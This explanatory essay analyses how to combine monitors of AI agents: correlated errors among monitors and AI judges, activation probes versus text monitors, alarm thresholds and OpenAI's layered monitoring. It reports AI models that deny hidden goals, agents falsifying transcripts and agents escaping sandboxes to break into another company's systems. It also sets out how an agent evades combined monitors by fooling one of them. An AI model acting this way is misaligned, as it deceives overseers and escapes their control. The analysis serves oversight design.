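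| Correlation between errors | 3 monitors catch | 10 monitors catch | Infinitely many catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 87% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 62% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 38% | 42% |

At d′ = 1.5 and a 1% false-alarm rate, ten monitors with a correlation of 0.25 do about as well as three independent ones.

This theory has roots in hearing research. In *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, Sorkin and Dai (1993) modeled a group of observers pooling what they detect as if it were one listener detecting a sound spread over several partly correlated channels. How well an ideal group performs depends on how many members it has, how correlated their observations are, and how their individual sensitivities vary.

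Correlation between monitors can improve detection when their sensitivities differ. Suppose a behaviour monitor with a d′ of 1.5 gives long sessions higher scores, whether or not they are fakes. Session length alone can't distinguish fakes, so its d′ is 0. But if its correlation with the behaviour monitor's score is 0.6, the developer can subtract the part of the score that length explains. This removes some of the random variation and raises d′ to 1.5/√(1 − 0.6²), or about 1.88, so the monitor catches 33% of fakes instead of 20%. This doesn't work for two monitors that are about equally good, because subtracting one score from the other would also remove most of the evidence.

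### Common causes

Safety engineers usually think about shared failures as events that disable several protections at once. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of how the Large Hadron Collider protects itself and its staff, gives a simple formula for two safeguards:

P(both fail) = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

Here q_cc is the chance that a common cause defeats both monitors, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each fails for its own reasons when no common cause is present. If q₁ and q₂ are both 0.1 and q_cc is zero, both monitors fail 1% of the time. If q_cc is 0.05, this rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%.

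The same reasoning applies to Dung and Mai's ten mediocre safeguards, which together would fail once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If something disables all ten one time in a hundred, they fail together about one time in a hundred, which is no better than the single good safeguard they were supposed to outperform.

Building safeguards in different ways makes them less likely to fail from a common cause but doesn't rule it out, because two safeguards can be independent for one kind of failure and not for another. The collider's operators can detect a developing fault from electrical measurements, from the position of the particle beam, or from particles that stray out of it. These measurements are very different, but, as Sakharov points out, different monitoring systems may still rely on the same equipment to dump the beam. An AI developer could easily make the equivalent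 mistake. An output monitor, a behaviour monitor and a probe have little in common, but if all three send their alarms to one reviewer, they all fail when that reviewer is overwhelmed.

Engineers often use the beta factor to summarise how likely redundant components are to fail together. It is the fraction of a component's failures that come from events that disable the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) puts it at roughly 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher for components that share their design, environment or maintenance. AI models have a lot of all three in common, since their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods.

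### Nine judges and two votes

Companies often use AI models to grade other models' answers, and some use a panel of these judges, hoping their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether they do, using nine models from seven families, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct.

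The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges together provided about 2.2 effective votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). Five judges provided 1.96, and no number of similar judges could provide more than about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. An average judge made about 325 mistakes, so all eight other judges were also wrong on roughly 16% of them. That is well above the usual beta factor for redundant equipment, which is the share of a component's failures that also affect its backups. When all nine judges agreed on an answer, they were right only 91% of the time.

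Kohli repeated the test on sentence pairs from another collection and on a task with two hypotheses to choose between.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority vote correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choice of hypothesis | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers to learn from.

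Kohli found that the difficulty of the questions explained little of the judges' shared errors. He estimated how accurate the majority vote would have been if the judges had erred independently on questions of similar difficulty. For the first task, the estimate was about 94%, which is 22 percentage points above the actual accuracy, and difficulty accounted for only about 7% of that gap. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a question that is easy for people may be hard for every AI model. The distinction matters little to a developer, because a fake that is hard for every monitor to detect gets through whatever the reason.

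The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to panels, because the best judge is easy to pick once the answers are known. Qwen3-32B was best on the first task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, so a developer who picked the best judge from the first task's results would not have had the best judge for the second.

Panels can also do well despite correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges at Amazon (seven models with three prompts each) to check labels on product descriptions. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but no single judge did better than the panel. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. These figures are probably a little high, because Scarinci and colleagues counted an existing label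 as correct whenever the panel agreed with it. An expert checked 400 of those labels and found that 12 were wrong.

### Changing the family

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found little sign that using judges from different developers stops them from sharing errors. Its main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with two prompts each. The judges chose the better of two answers. Over 1,133 pairs of answers, the average correlation between their errors was 0.21, which made the ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

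The researchers had predicted that judges built on the same model would share more errors than judges built on different models. On this dataset, the same-model judges shared slightly fewer. The prediction held on a second dataset, but the panel was still equivalent to only 3.36 independent judges.

The more accurate judges made more similar errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three rival companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three rivals alone, because the greater independence didn't make up for the weaker models' errors. The mixed panel did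 better on a dataset about safety, where the leading models were much less accurate.

All these judges were grading text, not looking for misbehaviour. A judge comparing two answers can expect one to be better, while a monitor may read a thousand honest sessions before it reads a dishonest one. The correlations among judges therefore can't be assumed to hold for monitors.

*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) came closer to the real task. It used 24 open-weight models as output monitors on 1,375 short programs, 172 of which contained a deliberate hidden fault. The models descended from nine separately trained originals, so they formed nine lineages. Scores on the faulty programs had an average correlation of about 0.18 among the weak monitors, but 0.58 among the competent ones, even across lineages.

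Some agreement between monitors is harmless, because good monitors all detect the obvious faults. Bad monitors disagree because they make different mistakes, so a developer who picks monitors for their disagreement may end up with a set of bad ones. In Jha's tests, choosing monitors purely for low correlation gave results close to guessing.

But if good monitors find the same faults easy to catch, the remaining faults are hard for all of them, and an agent trying to evade detection would do best with those. Adding a monitor from another lineage didn't help measurably more than adding an equally skilled one from the same lineage. The best pair of monitors scored 0.808, where a perfect monitor would score 1, and the best single monitor scored 0.803. Jha attributes the difference to chance.

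Jha cites earlier work by Koran and colleagues, who found that most groups of five differently prompted monitors beat one call to a stronger model at about the same cost. Jha found a similar gain when comparing a group with an ordinary member rather than its best one. So using a group is reasonable when a developer doesn't know which monitor is best, but less useful otherwise.

Jha's results were also fragile. With 22 monitors, those from the same lineage seemed to agree significantly more than the rest, but the difference was no longer significant after Jha added two monitors. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for the much larger models that leading companies use, or for agents that work for hours.

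### What a probe can add

Jha's monitors differed from one another, but they all read the same program. Probes might be more independent because they read a model's activations instead. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes recognised conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm about as well as medium-sized AI models that read the text, and used far less compute. These early results did not settle whether probes are more independent, or whether some dangerous states are visible only in activations.

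*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* sets out a simple three-step argument that, in principle, no monitors of AI models are independent.

1. Let V be everything an observer can see, and suppose that it includes everything the AI model has read and written. The model's weights are fixed, so its activations A are a fixed function of V, written A = f(V).
2. A probe applies some rule h to the activations. Its verdict is h(A) = h(f(V)), which is also a rule for judging V.
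3. An observer free to use any rule at all could use this one. The best possible reader of V therefore does at least as well as the best possible probe.

In terms of conditional mutual information, with Y standing for whether the model misbehaves,

I(Y; A | V) = 0

Once V is known, the activations have nothing left to reveal about Y.

The proposition is true but shouldn't discourage anyone much, because real text monitors fall far short of the best possible reader. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but most people would have to do some work to find them. The AI model has already done a great deal of computation on the text, and a probe can use the result without repeating it. A text monitor would have to work out the same thing itself, perhaps with a smaller model and fewer examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* therefore treats a probe's advantage over a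 particular text monitor as real but limited, since it doesn't prove that the activations contained information a better reader couldn't get from the text.

The argument also fails if the observer can't see everything that went into the activations. The observer might not see the agent's instructions or written reasoning, or might not know which AI model produced the text, which matters because the function f is different for every model.

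### Two models and one denial

The best evidence so far that probes add something comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement the AI model had good reason to believe was false. Most of the lies were evident from the conversation itself, as when an assistant reads one result and reports another.

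The researchers then tested the probes on agents given an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden one as well. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, and the best text monitor that read only the agent's actions, not its reasoning, reached 97.7%. On a second set of tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

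These wins are narrow, and the comparison favoured the probes because the text monitors couldn't see the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions). The activations the probes used depended on everything the agent had read, presumably including the order to do the hidden task. A model that misbehaves on its own initiative would have no such order for a probe to detect.

Two high AUROCs also don't show how much combining the monitors would help. If the scores were bell-shaped with equal spread, the probe's 98.7% would correspond to a d′ of about 3.1 and the text monitor's 97.7% to about 2.8. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe alone would catch about 79% of the bad steps. The two monitors together would catch about 97% if their errors were independent, about 87% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and no more than the probe alone if the correlation were about 0.9.

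In another, more revealing experiment, they used AI models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. One of these models, for example, invents citations when someone asks about AI safety. If a user asks whether it has the goal of inventing citations, it lies and says no, while a model with a different hidden goal can truthfully give the same answer. In a comparison of this kind, with the models' written reasoning removed, a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. It caught 94% of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 3%.

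No monitor that reads only the text can tell the lies from the honest denials. The words are the same in both cases, so the monitor's scores have the same distribution and its AUROC is 0.5. The proposition about activations still holds, because the two cases differ in the models' weights, which the text doesn't contain. An observer who knew how each model had been trained could tell the cases apart without a probe.

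The probes did less well on some of the other models. Across eight models with hidden goals, the probes' AUROCs were between 90.4% and 99.7% on five, 81% and 83% on two, and 63% on one. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the last model doesn't believe it has the goal it was trained to have. A simpler method, which compares how likely the model was to admit the lie with how likely it was to deny it, did as well as the probes, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against their 90.8%. This method also uses information that isn't in the text, so its success is better evidence for looking beyond the text than for using probes in particular.

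For one model, the probe's detection rate depended on the type of customer the model was talking to. The model steered paying business customers toward a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied it when asked. The probe caught 94% of these false denials. When the system prompt identified the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally but still denied having the goal. The probe flagged only 2% of those denials, perhaps because the model did not "believe" it had the goal when talking to free customers. A developer who questioned the model only as a free customer would probably have missed the goal.

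### Eggs that are hard to copy

Some host birds check their eggs for traits that seem to have evolved to vary independently. Suppose the females of a species lay eggs in four colours and with four spot sizes. If colour and spot size vary independently, there are 16 kinds of egg, and a parasite's egg laid in a random nest matches both traits one time in 16. If each colour always comes with a particular spot size, there are only four kinds. An egg that matches the host's colour then also matches its spots, so the host would learn nothing by checking the spots as well.

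Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, tested whether parasites push their hosts toward the first arrangement. They studied eggs from 22 species of warbler and weaver, collected in Zambia mostly between the 1970s and the 1990s. Cuckoo finches or diederik cuckoos parasitised 12 of the species in that area, and the other 10 had no record of either parasite there. They measured nine traits for each species, covering brightness, colour as birds see it, and the size, contrast and spread of the markings.

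They summarised the variety of a species' eggs by their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an egg is. For traits with bell-shaped distributions it is, apart from a constant,

entropy = (ln σ₁ + ln σ₂ + … + ln σ₉) + ½ ln(det R)

The first part grows with the spread σ of each trait. In the second, R is the table of correlations between the traits. Its determinant, det R, is 1 when no traits are correlated and falls toward 0 as the traits become predictable from one another. With only two traits, det R equals 1 − r², where r is their correlation. A correlation of 0.5 then lowers the entropy by 0.14, and one of 0.9 lowers it by 0.83.

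Parasitised species had eggs with higher entropy. The part that reflects correlation between traits was clearly higher in these species (p = 0.0006), and stayed so when the researchers changed how they classified doubtful hosts or allowed for how closely the species were related. The part that reflects the spread of each trait was also higher, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.034) and the result didn't hold under all of these changes. Caves and colleagues conclude that hosts mainly evolved less predictable combinations of traits. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for greater spread, although the estimated difference in spread was larger (0.63 against 0.40).

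A comparison between species can't prove that parasites caused the difference. Village weavers in two populations without parasites lost much of the variety in their eggs in under 200 years. This supports a causal role for parasites, but it shows an effect on variety in general, not on correlation.

Independent traits may also make other defences less necessary. A follow-up paper, *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* (Caves, Dixit and colleagues, 2021), looked at how similar the eggs in a single nest were. A host whose own eggs all look alike should notice a foreign one more easily and throw out fewer of her own by mistake. Among parasitised species, those with the least predictable combinations of traits tended to have less uniform eggs within each nest. The researchers suggest that once one defence stops most parasites, there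 is little pressure to evolve the other.

If every genuine test run already produces an unpredictable code, a developer could borrow the birds' method by having a separate system record a second, unrelated code. Forging one code would not help an agent forge the other. This would stop false reports of test results, but it would not stop an agent from running every test honestly and doing the rest of its work badly on purpose.

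### Fakes chosen to pass

Parasites in these species lay more or less at random among their hosts' nests. If a cuckoo finch could inspect a nest and lay only where her egg matched, the hosts' odds of one in 16 would no longer apply. Selection among an AI agent's fakes can similarly invalidate such odds.

Suppose 95% of an agent's fakes are ordinary and 5% are "quiet", meaning that they leave little trace in its commands or its activations. A behaviour monitor and a probe each miss 10% of the ordinary fakes and 90% of the quiet ones, and the two monitors' errors are independent within each kind. Now suppose each new batch of fakes has the same mix of ordinary and quiet ones as the fakes that got past both monitors in the previous batch.

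| Batch | Share of quiet fakes | Each monitor misses | Both miss | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 14% | 5% | 0.25 |
| Second | 81% | 75% | 66% | 0.52 |
| Third | 99.7% | 90% | 81% | 0.02 |

A developer who tested the monitors on the first batch would find a moderate correlation between their errors and a pair that catches 95% of fakes. Two batches later, the pair catches 19% and the correlation has fallen almost to zero. The correlation fell because nearly all the fakes are now of one kind, and the monitors' errors on that kind were always independent. A low correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that monitors work well together.

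Hossain and colleagues describe a related problem in panels of judges. When errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation across the panel can fall while its majority decisions get worse.

A better test is how many fakes the second monitor catches among those that the first one missed. In the first batch, the probe misses 14% of all fakes but 36% of those that got past the behaviour monitor. That gives the developer some warning, but too little, since by the third batch the probe misses 90% of the fakes that got past the behaviour monitor. Jha's faulty programs and the hidden tasks that Hollinsworth and colleagues gave their agents had not been through several rounds of selection against the monitors, so their results are closer to the first batch than to the third.

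## How alarms are combined and what false alarms cost

Even monitors with independent errors help only if the developer can act on their alarms. When misbehaviour is rare, most alarms interrupt honest work, and somebody has to check each one. Optimists and pessimists therefore also disagree about how great a burden false alarms impose. Combined monitors might provide enough evidence to catch nearly all misbehaviour and still raise more alarms than anyone can investigate.

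### How much evidence is enough

Engineers and psychologists worked out a rule for this in the 1950s, when they developed signal detection theory to study radar and hearing. The rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a piece of evidence turns up in bad cases than in harmless ones. If 30% of faked test reports contain a certain odd phrase and 2% of honest ones do, the phrase has a likelihood ratio of 15. A receiver should raise the alarm when

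P(evidence | bad) / P(evidence | harmless) > [P(harmless) / P(bad)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The first bracket is the odds that a case is harmless before anyone looks at the evidence. The rule is to raise the alarm when the average cost of staying silent, P(bad | evidence) × cost of a miss, is larger than the average cost of raising it, P(harmless | evidence) × cost of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is bad after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Substituting this into the comparison gives the formula.

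Suppose 100 of a million agent runs are bad, so the odds that a run is harmless are 9,999 to 1. Checking a false alarm costs $20 of a reviewer's time, and missing a bad run costs $20,000. The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the evidence is in a bad run as in a harmless one. To justify an alarm, it has to exceed 9,999 × 20/20,000, or about 10, and the odd phrase is just strong enough. If a miss costs only $2,000, the ratio has to exceed about 100.

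The costs can change a monitor's performance enormously. Here is what one monitor with a d′ of 2 and bell-shaped scores would do if the developer always followed the rule:

| Cost of a miss | Likelihood ratio needed | Bad runs caught, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 100 | 10 | about 480 |
| $20,000 | 10 | 44 | about 15,700 |
| $200,000 | 1 | 84 | about 159,000 |

Other safeguards also affect the choice of threshold. OpenAI says in its account of how it manages risk that it uses both monitors and sandboxes, which are sealed-off computers for agents to work in. A working sandbox makes a miss less harmful, so the developer can raise the threshold and accept more misses. But if an agent gets out, a threshold that relied on the sandbox will be too high.

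### Why predators leave poor mimics alone

The rule also explains why a bird might spare a hoverfly even if it could tell it from a wasp. For the bird, raising the alarm means leaving the insect alone, a miss means getting stung, and a false alarm means losing a meal. Suppose a sting is 20 times as bad as a lost meal. If half the striped insects are wasps, the bird should avoid any insect with a likelihood ratio above 1 × 1/20, or 0.05. A poor mimic's appearance might be five times as common among harmless insects as among wasps, which gives a ratio of 0.2, so the bird should still avoid it.

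If only one striped insect in 100 is a wasp, the threshold rises to 99/20, or about 5, and the bird should eat the poorly disguised mimic. But if a sting were as bad as losing 1,000 meals, the threshold would fall to about 0.1 and the mimic would be safe again. A poor disguise can therefore be good enough when the copied species is common or dangerous.

Experiments on birds show at least that crude resemblance can protect an insect. Chittka and Osorio describe 1935 experiments in which Mostler gave insects to hand-reared birds that had never met a wasp. The birds eagerly attacked wasps, bees and their mimics at first, but after an encounter with a wasp they also avoided fairly crude mimics.

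Field experiments on coral snake mimicry tested whether the protection depends on the copied species living nearby. Coral snakes are venomous and have red, yellow and black rings, and several harmless American kingsnakes have similar rings. Pfennig, Harcombe and Pfennig (2001), in *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry*, put out ringed, striped and plain plasticine snakes in the Carolinas and Arizona, then checked them for tooth and claw marks. Predators avoided the ringed snakes where coral snakes live. Outside that range, they attacked the ringed snakes at least as readily as the others.

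*Mimicry on the edge* (Harper and Pfennig, 2007) compared predator attacks on good and poor plasticine copies of the coral snake. Well inside the coral snake's range, predators avoided both kinds. Near the edge, where coral snakes are rare, they attacked the poor copies more than the good ones. The decision rule predicts this pattern, although plasticine snakes don't move and predators near the edge may differ in other ways from those further in.

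In the example, honest work makes up 99.99% of runs, so a developer who can tolerate few false alarms has to let through even crude imitations of it. A misbehaving agent may therefore never need a good disguise. Hoverflies, which are harmless but look dangerous, benefit in the same way. Birds often meet stinging insects and risk a sting if they mistake one for a hoverfly, so they leave even crude mimics alone.

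### Taking a longer look

A receiver can get better evidence by taking more time. Chittka and Osorio explain that bees, mice and people all tell things apart more accurately when they have longer, because their senses are noisy and they need to accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold. A mushroom collector can examine a possible death cap for as long as necessary, but a bird watching an insect that is about to fly off has to decide quickly.

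If each moment of looking provides independent evidence, separation grows with the square root of time. A monitor that reaches a d′ of 1 after one minute would reach 2 after four minutes and 4 after sixteen. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would catch 9%, 37% and 95% of fakes. (Real evidence runs out sooner than this, since rereading the same test log reveals little that is new.)

Chittka and Osorio suggest an experiment to test whether time pressure protects poor mimics. A bird would choose among bitter red prey, edible orange-red prey and edible blue prey. It should eat both edible kinds when it has plenty of time, but only the blue when hurried, giving up half its food to avoid eating bitter prey by mistake. When they wrote in 2007, nobody had measured the trade-off between speed and accuracy in predatory birds. The great tits in Cambridge, which could study motionless insects for weeks,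 distinguished wasps from very good copies, but that experiment didn't vary the time they had to decide.

AI developers have the same problem when they want to stop an agent before it does harm. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that having a second AI model check every step often adds too much cost and delay to be practical. They built a probe with only about 350,000 adjustable numbers to detect people using an AI model for cyberattacks. In a test with 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on one extra graphics processor slowed the model's output by 0.6%.

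The probe was both quicker and more accurate here. Alfano and colleagues set both monitors to flag no more than 5% of a set of difficult but harmless sessions. The probe then caught 93.1% of harmful passages, and an AI model that read the text caught 72.7%. The test is better evidence about misuse by people than about deception by AI models, because the users might have been hiding their aims but the model had no reason to hide from the probe. The probe was also trained on labels from AI models that read text, which could spend much longer on each passage than a monitor working in real time.

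Probes have usually been less accurate than AI models that read text, so developers often let a probe select suspicious cases for a slower model to examine. This saves time on most sessions, but the slower model can't catch anything the probe fails to select.

### A million runs

In the earlier example of a million runs, 100 of them bad, the developer might have two monitors with independent errors, each with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. The developer could use just one monitor, investigate only when both raise an alarm, or investigate when either does.

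| Rule | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both must alarm | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| Either may alarm | 99 | about 19,900 | 0.5% |

Requiring both monitors to raise an alarm catches nine fewer bad runs than using one monitor, but it removes 99% of the false alarms. If each check takes ten minutes, this reduces the reviewers' work from about 1,680 hours, most of a person's working year, to 30 hours. Checking every alarm from either monitor nearly doubles the work of using one monitor and catches nine more bad runs.

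Whether to require both alarms or accept either depends on the costs of a miss and a false alarm. When both monitors raise an alarm, the likelihood ratio is (0.9/0.01)² = 8,100. Since the prior odds of harmlessness are 9,999 to 1, investigating is worthwhile if a miss costs more than 1.2 times as much as a false alarm. When only one raises an alarm, the ratio is (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.01 × 0.99), or about 9, and a miss must cost more than about 1,100 times as much, or $22,000 if each check costs $20. A developer worried about a leap-year bug should require both alarms, while one worried about an agent copying itself to an outside computer should probably accept either.

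Both rules throw away information, because they treat a score just above the threshold like one far above it. A weighted sum keeps that information. When monitors' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add:

ln(combined ratio) = ln(first monitor's ratio) + ln(second monitor's ratio)

For bell-shaped scores with equal spread, each logarithm is a straight-line function of the monitor's score, so adding the scores with the right weights gives the best possible decision. Two monitors like these would catch 92 bad runs instead of 81, with about 100 false alarms. They could catch 99 with about 2,750 false alarms instead of 19,900.

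### When the agent fools one monitor

If both monitors must raise an alarm, an agent that is trying to evade detection has to evade only one of them. Suppose the probe cannot distinguish the agent's bad runs from honest work, and so flags just 1% of them. The behaviour monitor still flags 90 of the 100 bad runs, but only about one of those also triggers the probe, so the rule that gave the developer the fewest false alarms now misses almost every bad run.

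Accepting either alarm would still catch 90 but would raise 19,900 false alarms. The comparison is fairer if every rule is adjusted to produce about 100 false alarms. The figures again assume that scores follow a bell curve.

| Rule, at about 100 false alarms | Bad runs caught | Caught if the agent fools one monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Both must alarm | 81 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 92 | 12 |
| Either may alarm, with stricter thresholds | 63 | 39 |

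Adding the monitors' scores in a weighted sum is the best rule against the fakes that the developer expected. It works poorly once an agent has beaten one monitor, because that monitor's low suspicion score cancels a high one from the other. Letting either monitor raise an alarm is less efficient against the expected fakes, but this rule keeps more than half its detection rate when one monitor is beaten. To choose between the two rules, a developer has to guess how likely the agent is to beat a monitor.

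A third monitor makes the choice easier. If it is as good as the other two and the developer investigates whenever any two monitors raise an alarm, the system catches 97 bad runs with about 300 false alarms. If the agent fools one monitor, the other two still catch 81. This is good evidence for the optimists, since 300 checks would take a reviewer little more than a week. But if the agent fools two monitors, the system catches only about two bad runs, and correlated errors would make all these figures worse.

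### From a score to an alarm

These calculations assume that a threshold will produce the false-alarm rate the developer set it for. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested that assumption on four datasets. In one, an agent built on a small AI model read tool results that contained planted instructions, and the monitors predicted from the model's activations whether the agent would obey them. The agent tried each case ten times. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, which most developers would consider good.

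The audit used separate cases to choose a threshold that should have produced false alarms in at most 5% of cases, then locked it before the test. In 38 test cases the agent obeyed the planted instructions at least once, and this monitor caught none of them at that threshold.

If harmful and harmless scores had followed bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.922 would put their means about 2 standard deviations apart (d′ ≈ 2). The monitor would then have caught roughly 29% of the harmful attempts, even with a threshold strict enough to allow for ten attempts per case. It caught none because at least one harmless case used to set the threshold scored as high as any harmful attempt in the test.

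A few high-scoring harmless cases can make a monitor with a high AUROC miss every bad case at a low false-alarm rate. If 6% of harmless cases score higher than all the bad ones and the monitor ranks everything else perfectly, its AUROC is 0.94, but it catches nothing at a 5% false-alarm rate.

The result needs some caution. The test had fewer than the 40 harmful cases that the audit's plan required, so the paper calls it "support-insufficient". The paper also describes the ten attempts per case as a stress test, and an agent in ordinary use might get only one. On two other datasets, monitors that combined activations with the visible text were useful, but much less so than their AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 might suggest. They caught 64% and 72% of bad cases at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms.

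Thresholds could also give too many false alarms. In the planted-instruction test, thresholds meant to give false alarms in 10% of cases gave them in 18.7% to 20.0%. A developer who had hired enough reviewers for the expected number of alarms would have needed about twice as many reviewers.

Repeated checks are another source of unexpected alarms. If a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate each time it checks, and an honest task gives it ten independent chances to raise an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

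1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest session with 20 independent checks has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. This problem is severe for agents, because one session can contain hundreds of commands. Keeping false alarms to 1% of honest sessions with 200 independent checks would require a false-alarm rate of only about 0.005% per check. Fewer honest sessions are flagged when errors are correlated. If a harmless session that looks odd sets off the same alarm ten times, the developer still has only one session to investigate, so a 5% rate per check could produce a rate per session as low as 5%.

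Low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. Suppose a developer collects m harmless sessions and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. If the true false-alarm rate at some threshold is α, the chance that all m sessions score below it anyway is (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than α, the developer needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

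Limiting the false alarm rate to 5% requires 59 independent harmless sessions, and limiting it to 10% requires 29. The audit's fourth dataset had only 23, too few to set any threshold under the paper's rule, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.874. A 0.1% limit requires 2,995 sessions and would still allow 1,000 false alarms in a million runs. Companies with busy agents can easily collect that many sessions, but the sessions must also resemble the agents' future work, which no sample size can guarantee.

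### OpenAI's layers

In its October 2026 description, OpenAI divides its internal monitoring into four automated layers, followed by human response. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, layer 1 is an AI reviewer, layer 2 is an agent that investigates, and layer 3 is an automated investigation. People are then meant to intervene before an incident gets worse.

The order makes economic sense if each layer passes on only the cases it finds suspicious. Probes are cheap enough to run on everything, while an investigation costs far more. To see what such a sequence could achieve, suppose that every automated layer passes on 95% of the bad runs it receives and 5% of the harmless ones, and that errors are independent. (OpenAI's own rates may be very different.)

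| After | Bad runs left | Harmless runs left | Odds of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100 | 999,900 | 9,999 to 1 |
| Probes | 95 | 49,995 | 526 to 1 |
| Model reviewer | 90 | 2,500 | 28 to 1 |
| Investigating agent | 86 | 125 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Automated investigation | 81 | 6 | 0.08 to 1 |

People would receive about 87 cases, nearly all of them real. Under the decision rule, the probes in the first layer should have a low threshold, because a false alarm from a probe uses only a little computing time. The first layer can therefore have a 5% false-alarm rate, which would be unworkable if a person had to review every alarm. Later layers cost more to run, but a much larger share of the cases they check are real.

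A sequence like this is also a version of "all must alarm", because an agent that fools the probes never reaches the reviewer, however good the reviewer is. The developer can reduce this risk by sending some sessions to the later layers whatever the probes find, or by letting the model reviewer read everything, if that is affordable. If a developer reports only that its first layer flags 95% of simulated attacks, outsiders still don't know what share of attacks reaches a person, which is 81% in the example.

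OpenAI checks its system against recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people attack the monitoring. With one monitor and a million runs, about 990,000 runs raise no alarm, and ten of those are bad. Staff auditing at random would have to check more than 250,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding even one bad run. Sampling heavily from sessions that scored just below the threshold or that gave agents unusual access would work better, but it would still miss an agent whose score was ordinary.

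OpenAI reported that an earlier version of its monitor flagged every session that employees had reported themselves, as well as others they hadn't. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts that people had to review, which was a manageable number. The match with employee reports is weak evidence about the detection rate, because employees probably notice mainly the obvious cases.

### The sessions nobody monitors

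In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites OpenAI's report on the break-in. According to OpenAI, the chain-of-thought monitor it was using by the time of the report would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor wasn't running on those agents when the break-in happened.

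The incident is therefore poor evidence that monitoring fails, as Henry argues against a physicist who cited it as proof. It isn't strong evidence that monitoring works either, because OpenAI was judging its own system against an attack whose details it already knew, and developers can usually find a monitor that would have caught the last incident. The written record wasn't entirely reliable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes it found were all small, but it couldn't rule out having missed better falsifications. The published reports don't show that anyone read the activations of the main AI model involved, during or after the incident.

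Lack of coverage is a common cause of failure, and no rule for combining alarms can fix it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses the coverage of safeguards in internal evaluations as part of its explanation of the break-in. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe three weeks of tests that outsiders ran soon afterwards to measure coverage. The testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had access to OpenAI's code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They studied the system as it stood on 21 July and found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring.

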